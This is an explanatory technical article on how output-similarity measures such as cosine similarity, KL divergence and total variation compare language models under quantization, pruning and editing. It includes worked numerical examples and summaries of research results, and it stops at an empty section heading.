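# Output-similarity measures for neural networks and the information they discard

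## What is compared when two networks' outputs are compared

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers. Two networks that receive the same input usually produce somewhat different lists. An output-similarity measure condenses these differences, over a whole set of inputs, into one score of how alike the networks are. Often one network, the changed model, is a copy of the other, the reference model, with altered weights. Weights are the stored numbers that determine what a network computes.

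A single score is appealing because it replaces a large amount of data. According to *Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, the recorded outputs of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one standard test text fill 37 GiB. The average divergence between these outputs and those of a copy less than a third the model's size is 0.031.

Engineers who compress models rely on output-similarity scores. Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory) and pruning (removing weights or whole layers) leave a network that behaves almost like the original, and there are many ways to do either. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community published hundreds of quantized versions of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running every benchmark on every version takes a lot of compute,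 so engineers measure how much each version's outputs differ from the original's and use that difference as a proxy for quality.

Auditors worry that the provider of a hosted API, which runs a model on the provider's machines and returns only its replies, could quietly route a request to a cheaper substitute. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the customer cannot confirm which model answered, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one in service. This worry has some basis, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama endpoints deviated from the reference weights. Such deviations are not necessarily fraud. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service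 and third parties running its open weights, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to misused decoding settings.

Researchers who study the inside of a network change it on purpose. Some perform an ablation, switching off one part to see how the outputs change. Others edit a few weights to replace a single fact and aim to leave everything else unchanged. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define success at leaving everything else unchanged as similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit on unrelated questions.

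### From a prompt to a text

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A language model reads it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of logits: one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Quantization leaves the vocabulary alone, as *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out, so each entry of the vector refers to the same token in both models and the two vectors line up. The softmax function then turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

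$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. The user or provider chooses the temperature $T$. At $T=1$ the formula uses the logits unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

Next the software picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the token to the end of the text, the model processes the longer text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) notes that the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models are a temperature of 0.7 and sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens. It reports that under recommended settings of this kind, sampling makes even an unquantized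 model's evaluation results vary by about 1% from run to run.

Two models can be compared by their logits, their distributions, their chosen tokens, their finished texts or the answers those texts contain, and agreement at a later stage does not imply agreement at an earlier one. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide for engineers who check a new implementation of a model against a trusted one, recommends comparing logits rather than tokens because two models can pick the same token from quite different logits. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) similarly separates three effects of compression that a benchmark score combines: compression shifts the distribution, some of those shifts change the top-ranked token, and some of the changed tokens change the answer.

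### Teacher forcing and free generation

Two models given a single prompt have the same input, but when they are compared over a whole text, their inputs differ once they generate different tokens. Any later difference between their outputs reflects both the difference in weights and the difference in input.

The usual remedy is teacher forcing, which began as a training method; *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. The model predicts each token from a fixed preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself. In a comparison, both models score the same text position by position. Felicio used either the reference model's greedy replies or natural text as the shared text. The method is fast because a model can score a whole sequence in one pass but must generate a reply one token at a time. On 256 grade-school maths problems,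 *PRISM* (2026) reports that teacher-forced scoring of the model answers took 8.9 seconds, while generating replies took 556.7 seconds.

Teacher forcing hides how errors compound. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies how well a model can reconstruct a passage from a compressed form of it, found that reconstruction errors under teacher forcing were mostly in the first few positions. When the model had to continue from its own output, those early errors raised the mismatch to nearly 100% for the rest of the sequence. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) describes a compressed model that diverged little from the original on the original's text but sometimes wrote solutions that never ended when given long mathematical problems. Further training on its own generated text brought the compressed model's accuracy close to the original's at every length, which is good evidence that its unfamiliarity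 with such text had caused the failures.

Teacher forcing can also make a model look better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions where its own answer disagreed with the dataset's, and 37.6% of the answer tokens still matched. Part of the reason is that the model is given the earlier tokens of the dataset's answer when it predicts the next one. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

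Free generation avoids both problems, but the two replies soon diverge, and from then on the networks are no longer continuing the same text. A comparison can still locate the first token at which the replies differ. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured this for identical models running on different inference software and found that the replies diverged much earlier on difficult benchmarks.

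### Three formulas and a small example

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the changed model swapped the scores of the leading two.

| Next token | Reference logit | Changed logit | Reference probability | Changed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.574 | 0.348 |
| a | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.348 | 0.574 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$, here the logits:

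$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example it is 6/6.25, or 0.96.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the reference distribution $p$ with the changed distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

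KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. "Paris" contributes 0.574 × 0.5 and "a" contributes 0.348 × (−0.5), for a total of 0.113 nats (the unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural). KL is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it grows without bound as the changed model's probability for a token that the reference model uses approaches zero. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different value, although the two values are equal in this example because it is symmetric.

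Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that has moved. In the example it is 0.226, all of which moved from "Paris" to "a". Helcig and colleagues interpret one minus total variation as the highest rate at which random draws from the two models could agree under any pairing of the draws, which is about 77% in the example.

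Greedy decoding would produce different words from the two models, even though the cosine similarity of 0.96 between their logits looks high. The cosine distance (one minus the similarity) is about 40 times Modular's suggested tolerance of 0.001, and the KL divergence is about 11 times its suggested maximum of 0.01. The measured difference also depends on whether logits or probabilities are compared, and at what temperature. At $T=0.5$ the same logits give a total variation of 0.456, which approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, while the cosine between the logits stays at 0.96.

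### What a measure discards

In all of these cases, a measure discards whatever can change without changing the measure's value. Multiplying every logit of the changed model by ten leaves the cosine the same, though the distribution becomes far more concentrated. Adding ten to every logit instead leaves KL and total variation the same, because the softmax cancels the constant. That loss is harmless to anyone who cares only about probabilities. Other losses are less harmless. For example, total variation discards which token gains the probability. It is 0.226 whether the probability moves from "Paris" to "a" or, in a larger vocabulary, to "Berlin".

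Up to five successive reductions turn the full behaviour of two networks into a single score, and each can use only the information that the earlier ones kept.

1. Choice of inputs. Nobody can test every prompt, and differences on untested prompts cannot affect the score.
2. Choice of output stage. The comparison uses logits, distributions, tokens, texts or answers. Many multiple-choice benchmarks use even less, only the probabilities of a few candidate answers.
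3. Comparison at one position. Two vectors with an entry for every token in the vocabulary become one number, by way of a formula like those above.
4. Averaging. The numbers from thousands of positions become one. Modular advises engineers to look at the maximum as well, since a high maximum beside a low average points to a single bad position, and a high value of both points to a systematic fault.
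5. Scoring. An answer key turns each reply into right or wrong and a count turns those into a percentage, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

Not every measure involves all five. A comparison of two benchmark scores, for instance, never computes a distance at any position.

The choice of inputs gets the least attention, perhaps because it is made before any formula appears. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, compared open models at several levels of quantization. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests of stereotyping, but they introduced stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. This suggests that a set of short questions can miss behaviour that longer replies bring out. It is weaker evidence that compression causes bias,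 because the rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels, and Ferrara says that any upward trend depends on which model judges the answers.

### Outputs and internal representations

A network's outputs are the values its last layer produces. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers produce.

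Outputs and hidden layers call for different similarity measures. Each output has a fixed meaning, such as the probability of a particular class or token, so one can compare two networks output by output. The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, and two layers may hold the same information in a different order or a rotated form. Measures of representational similarity therefore usually disregard reordering, and many disregard rotation too. A measure that disregards reordering is unsuitable for outputs because it would treat a classifier certain of "cat" as equivalent to one certain of "dog".

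According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs do not imply similar representations, because networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. Similar outputs on one set of inputs also do not establish that the networks behave similarly in general, since those inputs may have been easy.

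### Distance from a reference and quality on a task

Output-similarity measures such as KL divergence and total variation show how far a model's outputs depart from the reference model's, not how good the model is, and a departure can be an improvement. Across 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Nikolić and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.72 between KL divergence and overall benchmark score, so versions further from the original tended to do worse. But the correlation was zero among the 17 versions closest to the original, which are the ones an engineer would most likely choose from, so most of the apparent relationship came from the badly damaged versions.

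The two standards also lead to different engineering decisions. Helcig and colleagues call a quantized model "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation caused by sampling. They call it "distribution-lossless" if its next-token distributions are practically indistinguishable from the original model's, which they take to mean an average overlap of at least 99%. Their method met the task standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight for some models, but needed 5 to 6 to meet the distribution standard.

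Confusing the standards can produce odd results. Liu and colleagues gave the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from a dataset used to check whether an edit has left other knowledge intact. The model's answers agreed in substance with the dataset's on only about a third of the questions, and even within that third they matched the exact wording only about 0.5% of the time. Judged by the answer key, the unedited model had preserved almost nothing, although any distance between the model and itself would have been zero.

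## Cosine similarity of output vectors

Engineers use cosine similarity mainly to check that a new implementation of a model reproduces a trusted one, and to decide which layers of a model to remove.

Modular provides a script that sends the same prompts to a model on its own inference engine, MAX, and to a reference implementation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The script records the logits for each of five generated tokens, using teacher forcing with the tokens that MAX chose. On three sample prompts, the average cosine distance is between 0.00012 and 0.00020, well below the suggested tolerance of 0.001. The script also prints the KL divergence, which ranks the prompts differently. "Once upon a time, in a faraway kingdom," has a larger cosine distance than "The capital of France is" but a smaller average KL divergence.

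The second use is choosing which layers to delete from a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its hidden state, and each layer adds something to that vector. If the addition hardly changes the vector's direction, deleting the layer should do little harm. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two scores based on this idea. Block Influence, from an earlier method named ShortGPT, averages the cosine between a layer's input and its output over many tokens. The other score compares the input of a run of consecutive layers with the output of the last one. With either score, a high cosine marks the layers to remove. Both scores compare hidden states rather than the network's final outputs, but they use the same cosine formula and have the same weaknesses.

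Scoring layers by cosine similarity takes little compute, because a single pass over a text yields the hidden states of every layer. It also needs no labelled answers. Measuring how much accuracy the model loses without each layer takes a separate run per layer. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning a quarter of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B took about 9 minutes by cosine and 4.6 hours by accuracy, averaged over four datasets.

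Cosine similarity also has a convenient fixed range, from −1 to 1. An average difference of 0.05 between two sets of logits is hard to interpret without knowing how large the logits are, whereas a cosine distance of 0.0001 seems to need no such context. This is because cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the vectors, but those lengths matter for logits.

### Three small examples

Each row below compares two logit vectors over a vocabulary of three tokens, at a temperature of 1.

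| Reference logits | Changed logits | Cosine | Reference probabilities | Changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 5 | 9.8, 10, 5 | 0.9998 | 0.548, 0.449, 0.004 | 0.449, 0.548, 0.004 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 0 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.63 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

The two leading tokens swap ranks between logits of (10, 9.8, 5) and (9.8, 10, 5), as in the "Paris" example, but here the cosine distance is only 0.00018, well within the limit of Modular's test. The KL divergence is 0.020, twice the suggested maximum. The top token changes because the first two logits differed by only 0.2. If the second logit had been 7 instead of 9.8, a change of the same size would not have affected the ranking, and the cosine similarity would have been similarly high.

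Tripling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (6, 3, 0) leaves the cosine at 1 but has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a third. Greedy decoding gives the same token either way, but sampling gives a token other than the most likely one a third of the time with the reference model and one time in twenty with the changed model. The KL divergence is 0.49, about 25 times its value for the swapped tokens.

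Subtracting 1 from every logit turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.63, which an engineer would take for a serious fault, but softmax gives them the same probabilities at every temperature.

Cosine similarity therefore does not measure differences in the scale of the logits, which affect the softmax probabilities, and it can change when a constant is added to every logit, which does not affect them. A cosine of exactly 1 guarantees that the two models rank all the tokens in the same order, since multiplying a vector by a positive number does not reorder its entries. Below 1, even at 0.9998, whether the rankings match depends on the gaps between the logits.

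### A shared offset

Adding a constant to every entry of both vectors causes the opposite error. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) rank the tokens in opposite orders, and their cosine is 0.2. Adding 10 to every entry raises the cosine to 0.989, and adding 100 raises it to 0.9999. Neither addition changes any probability, so the two models' predictions differ as much as before.

The general rule follows from separating each vector into its average and the variation around that average. If the entries of $a$ and $b$ have means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, then

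$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{m_a m_b + r\,s_a s_b}{\sqrt{(m_a^2+s_a^2)(m_b^2+s_b^2)}}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, the usual statistical measure of whether two lists rise and fall together. When the means are large, they swamp $r$. Two vectors that are completely unrelated ($r=0$) have a cosine of 0.9 if the mean of each is three times its standard deviation, and 0.99 if it is ten times. Means of opposite sign push the cosine towards −1 instead.

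Subtracting each vector's mean first corrects for constant offsets and turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. The pair that differed by a constant now scores 1, as it should, and the reversed pair scores −1. The pair with the swapped top entries drops from 0.9998 to 0.9975, a distance of 0.0025, which would fail Modular's test.

Cosine similarity still ignores scale after the mean is subtracted. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 0) become (1, 0, −1) and (3, 0, −3), and their cosine is still 1. It also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however improbable. Suppose that the logits of 100,000 tokens have a standard deviation of 2, and that two tokens whose logits are one unit apart hold nearly all the probability. Swapping those two logits moves 46% of the probability and changes the greedy choice, yet the mean-centred cosine between the original and swapped vectors is 0.9999975.

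*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of an offset ruining a real measurement. The paper compares 18 ways of scoring a verbal description of a neuron, such as "pets" for a neuron that responds to dogs and cats. Most of these scores compare two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the neuron responded, and the other records whether the concept was present. Cosine did well at first. It passed two sanity checks, which required the score to drop when the researchers randomly removed half of the concept labels or randomly doubled their number. On neurons whose function the researchers already knew, only Pearson correlation did better.

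Then they added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in an image model trained on a dataset of birds. They judged each measure by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every correct description scores higher than every wrong one. For cosine, this area fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their results table (the accompanying text gives 99% and 1%), while for all the other measures it did not change. The offset has no functional importance, because the next layer adds its own constant, which can absorb it. But it makes every neuron look permanently active, and cosine then gives higher scores to descriptions that fit almost any input.

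### A few entries can dominate

The offset can be concentrated in a few entries. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five entries of the hidden state can dominate the cosine in transformers. The numerator of the cosine formula is a sum with one term per entry, so they could calculate how much each entry contributes. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four older language models with 768 entries per hidden state. In the last layer of GPT-2, a single entry contributed 76% of the average cosine, and in two of XLNet's late layers, a single entry contributed 99% or more. Older word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector, had no such dominant entries.

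They also checked whether the large entries merely add a constant to every cosine, which would leave the differences between pairs informative. In the last layer of XLNet, they removed one entry and recomputed the cosines. The new values explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones, so the removed entry had largely determined which pairs looked alike.

These cosines compare tokens within one model, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing two models. The dominant entry in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If a changed model kept the 180 but replaced the other 767 entries with unrelated values of similar size, the cosine between the two models' hidden states would still be about 0.986.

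Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the large entries that dominate the cosine matter as much to the model's predictions. They set one entry at a time to zero and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The entries that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. To correct for this, Timkey and van Schijndel standardize the hidden states by subtracting each entry's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

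### From hidden states to probabilities

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured cosine similarity at three successive stages of a model's computation to explain why models with missing layers often do well on multiple-choice tests but fail at writing text. Their clearest case is Mistral-7B, a model with 7.1 billion parameters. They removed either eight attention layers, which let each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, or eight MLP layers, which process each vector separately. For retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents, they used E5-Mistral, a related model that turns texts into vectors.

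| Average score | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 13 datasets | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Multiple choice, 5 tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, 5 tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

Removing the attention layers slightly raised the multiple-choice average but cut the generation average by two fifths. Generation scores collapsed when the MLP layers were removed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the score fell from 48.4 to 36.2 without the attention layers and to 0 without the MLP layers.

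Guessing explains some of the contrast, since random answers would average about 40 on these multiple-choice tests and zero on the generation tests. But a score of 64.3 is far above 40, so guessing alone cannot explain why the multiple-choice scores stayed high. The two programming tests are weaker evidence than GSM8K because even the full model scored only 4.9 and 13.8 on them.

To trace the damage, He and colleagues examined another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, layer by layer. For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the hidden states with and without that layer, leaving all the others unchanged. They multiplied both hidden states by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into logits, then applied the softmax. This gave them one cosine each for the hidden states, logits and probabilities at every layer. They repeated this over many generation steps, on prompts that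 included multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems and open-ended writing tasks.

The hidden states stayed very similar, except at the first and last layers. The logits were even more similar, but the cosine similarity of the probabilities fluctuated widely from layer to layer. Since the method skips every later layer, the model would never generate a token from the distributions computed for an early layer. These comparisons show how the same small disturbance appears at each stage, not its final effect on the output.

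Two approximations account for the gap between logits and probabilities. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the logits $z$, and split it into a part that points along $z$ and a part $\Delta z_\perp$ at right angles to it. The part along $z$ only makes the vector longer or shorter, so it drops out. For a small change,

$$1-\cos(z,\,z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\|\Delta z_\perp\|^2}{2\|z\|^2}$$

The same formula holds for hidden states. For probabilities, one starts from the effect of a small logit change on the softmax. Each probability $p_i$ changes by about $p_i(\Delta z_i-\mu)/T$, where $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of $\Delta z$ and $T$ is the temperature. Putting this into the cosine formula and keeping the second-order terms gives

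$$1-\cos(p,\,p+\Delta p) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(\Delta z)}{2T^2}, \qquad r_i=\frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

The right-hand side is a variance with each token weighted in proportion to its squared probability. If the weights are the probabilities themselves, the same expression approximates the KL divergence. He and colleagues found that both approximations closely matched measured values, except for hidden states and logits at the first and last layers, where the changes are too large for a local approximation.

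For the swapped logits (10, 9.8, 5) and (9.8, 10, 5), the cosine distance is 0.00018 between the logits and 0.0197 between the probabilities, about a hundred times as large. The approximation predicts 0.0192 for the probabilities. The logit formula divides by the squared length of the whole logit vector, here 221. The probability formula has no such divisor, and it gives the most weight to the tokens that the model might produce. Adding a constant to every logit contributes nothing to the probability formula, because a constant has zero variance. Rescaling the logits affects the probability formula but not the logit formula.

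He and colleagues conclude that the logits are robust to pruning and that the softmax amplifies the damage. This describes the cosines correctly, but the probabilities are a fixed function of the logits, so any difference between the distributions was already present in the logits, and cosine similarity is not very sensitive to it. The apparent robustness of the logits is therefore partly a result of using cosine similarity. A large offset shared by all the logits would raise their similarity, and repeating the measurement with mean-centred logits would show how much of the effect this explains.

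He and colleagues also removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the final outputs as the models generated text. At all three stages, similarity was highest for the first generated token and lower afterwards. Because the models were generating freely, the later figures also reflect differences in input. The decline was also visible in the text. Given a simple word problem about selling hair clips, Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly with four attention layers removed but produced garbled characters with eight removed.

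A multiple-choice test avoids most of this because it uses only the first step, and only the scores of a few tokens such as A, B, C and D. He et al. found that these tokens usually had low probabilities, that pruning changed the scores of such tokens less, and that the top-scoring option often stayed the same. This fits the benchmark results well, but it is based on a small set of prompts.

In the same kind of comparison, a model quantized with AWQ, which compresses only the weights, stayed closer to the original at every stage than models pruned by removing layers or by setting half the weights in each layer to zero. The quantized model's KL divergence was almost flat over the first steps and rose sharply later. He and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to text that the model wrote after it had answered the question.

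### Where cosine works well

Cosine suits retrieval because many search systems rank documents by the cosine between each document's vector and the query's. Vector length doesn't affect these rankings, so a comparison that ignores length discards nothing the system uses. He and colleagues cite this as a reason to use cosine, along with its fit to tasks that select the option with the highest logit. The second reason is weaker because a high cosine ensures that the same option ranks first only when its margin is wide enough. When the top two logits are as close as 10 and 9.8, a small change can reverse their order.

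Cosine similarity also has the advantage of ignoring vector length, which varies greatly between hidden states. *PDTrim* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2025) found that the length of the hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B grows from 14 after the first layer to 620 after the last. This growth biases both the dot product and the Euclidean distance between a layer's input and output. The dot product makes deep layers look redundant because their longer vectors produce larger values, while Euclidean distance makes shallow layers look redundant because their shorter vectors produce smaller distances.

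They then used each measure to choose which 15% of the model's parameters to remove, and tested each pruned model on three benchmarks of everyday reasoning.

| Measure used for pruning | PIQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 77.04 | 56.99 | 51.19 |
| Dot product | 75.87 | 55.88 | 47.62 |
| Euclidean distance | 75.70 | 52.20 | 50.51 |

Cosine came first on all three, but the evidence is modest. Some gaps are around one point, the results come from a single model, and none of the pruned models did well on WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50.

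Hinostroza and colleagues compared a broader set of measures by using each to choose a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B to remove. They averaged the results over eight benchmarks, on which the intact model scored 70.0. Pruning by the cosine of hidden states left a score of 60.1. Measures that compared the model's final outputs with and without each layer did worse, with 56.2 for the cosine of the outputs and 55.4 for the divergence between them. Pruning by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, left only 47.1. Only pruning by the accuracy lost when each layer was missing did better than the cosine of hidden states, at 65.0, but its score depended on the data used to choose the layers. It dropped to 50.2 when they measured accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, while the cosine of hidden states gave about 60 with every dataset they used.

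Cosine similarity is a poor predictor of any single layer's importance. Across ten datasets, Hinostroza and colleagues compared each layer's cosine score with the change in accuracy after its removal. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo hardly changes the hidden state's direction, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% and reduced accuracy on one science test to chance.

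They also proved that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, a transformer can be built that answers everything correctly but answers everything wrongly once the layer with the lowest cosine-based importance score is removed. The construction needs later layers that magnify a tiny change, and other layers that make large changes to entries that don't affect the answer. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but OLMo's layer 16 suggests that trained models do at least contain later layers that magnify a tiny change.

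A measure can rank single layers badly and still select a tolerable set to remove, because many different sets may be about equally good. Hinostroza and colleagues found some support for this. After they briefly retrained the pruned models, it made little difference which quarter of the layers they had removed, and even a random choice was competitive. The choice mattered again when they removed half of the layers. Pruning by accuracy then scored 42.2, by cosine 31.2 and at random 20.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

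Some of the damage from pruning layers by cosine similarity comes from changes in vector length, which cosine ignores. Chen and colleagues found that every layer of LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-2-7B increases the magnitude of the hidden state, in one early layer by more than 70%. When a layer is removed, the next one therefore receives a vector that is too short. Later layers rescale their input to a standard size, so what they add stays about as large as before and is larger relative to the shortened vector. The difference in length then becomes a difference in direction in later layers.

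To correct this, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing factor on a small sample of text and multiply it into the weights before the gap, which adds no computation when the model runs. They removed 5 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B using Block Influence and measured perplexity on three test texts. The average was 28.7 without the correction and 14.6 with it, compared with 8.5 for the intact model. The rescaling accounts for only part of the gain, because their method also rescores the remaining layers after each removal.

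## Divergences between output distributions

Divergences compare probabilities instead of logits, so they avoid cosine similarity's problems with offsets and scale. The common divergences give largely similar values for changes among likely tokens, but very different values for changes among unlikely ones.

Besides KL divergence and total variation, two other measures are common. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two models from their midpoint, $m=(p+q)/2$:

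$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

Both are symmetric, like total variation. The KL divergence used so far, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the forward KL. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights each token by the changed model's probability instead. In each row below, 1% of the probability moves between tokens in a three-token vocabulary.

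| Reference | Changed | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.61, 0.39, 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.070 |
| 0.61, 0.39, 0.000001 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.0035 | 0.070 |

Total variation is the same in every row because it counts all moved probability equally. Forward KL is nearly 400 times larger when the 1% comes from a rare token that the changed model almost stops using. That token has a weight of only 0.01, but its probability falls by a factor of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2. Reverse KL is largest when the changed model starts to use a token that the reference model almost never produced. An engineer worried about lost abilities therefore has reason to use forward KL, and one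 worried about new, unwanted outputs has reason to check reverse KL as well.

If the rare token's probability fell to exactly zero, forward KL would be infinite. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, which can never exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) and 1 respectively, would hardly change from their values in the second row. The softmax never produces a zero in exact arithmetic, but low-precision arithmetic can round a tiny probability to zero, and sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens sets all the others to zero.

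For small changes that don't drastically alter any token's probability, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance are both about a quarter of KL, so all three rank such changes in almost the same order. Total variation has no fixed ratio to KL, but Pinsker's inequality limits it to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Modular's suggested maximum KL of 0.01 therefore allows at most 7% of the probability at a position to move. KL can be infinite even when total variation is tiny.

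Like total variation, the other measures ignore what the tokens mean. Moving 10% of the probability from "big" to "large" counts the same as moving 10% from "safe" to "unsafe" if the starting probabilities match.

### KL as half a variance

The earlier approximation of KL for small logit changes, half the variance of the change under the reference model's probabilities, takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in logit $i$ at a temperature of 1. The changed probabilities are

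$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Taking the log-ratio $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ and averaging it under $p$ gives an exact formula, in which $\mu=\sum_i p_i\Delta_i$ is the average change:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta_j}-\mu=\ln\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta_j-\mu}$$

For small $x$, $e^x\approx 1+x+x^2/2$. The linear terms average to zero because $\mu$ is the mean, and $\ln(1+y)\approx y$ for small $y$, which leaves

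$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\sum_j p_j(\Delta_j-\mu)^2=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

*SoftWater* (2026), which proposes a method for quantizing the layer that produces the logits, derives the same result from a Taylor series. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that KL divergence has this same approximation in both directions, so its asymmetry appears only with larger changes.

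The approximation gives 0.109 for the "Paris" example, where the exact KL is 0.113. It fails when the logits are tripled from (2, 1, 0) to (6, 3, 0), giving 0.85 instead of the exact 0.49.

The effect of a logit error on KL depends on the token's probability. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of one half by 0.1 adds over 200 times as much KL as doing the same to a token with a probability of one in a thousand. Total logit error can therefore be a poor guide to KL. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that, on a Phi model, one adjustment lowered KL while increasing total logit error.

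The same weighting helps explain why crude quantization can do so little harm. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. This turned the vectors entering the output layer by about 12 degrees on average, but the average KL was only 0.045 nats per token on web text, 0.090 on Wikipedia text and 0.079 on grade-school maths. They found that the output layer's geometry especially protects the scores of the top-ranked tokens, which have most of the weight in the variance.

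### Keeping only the top tokens

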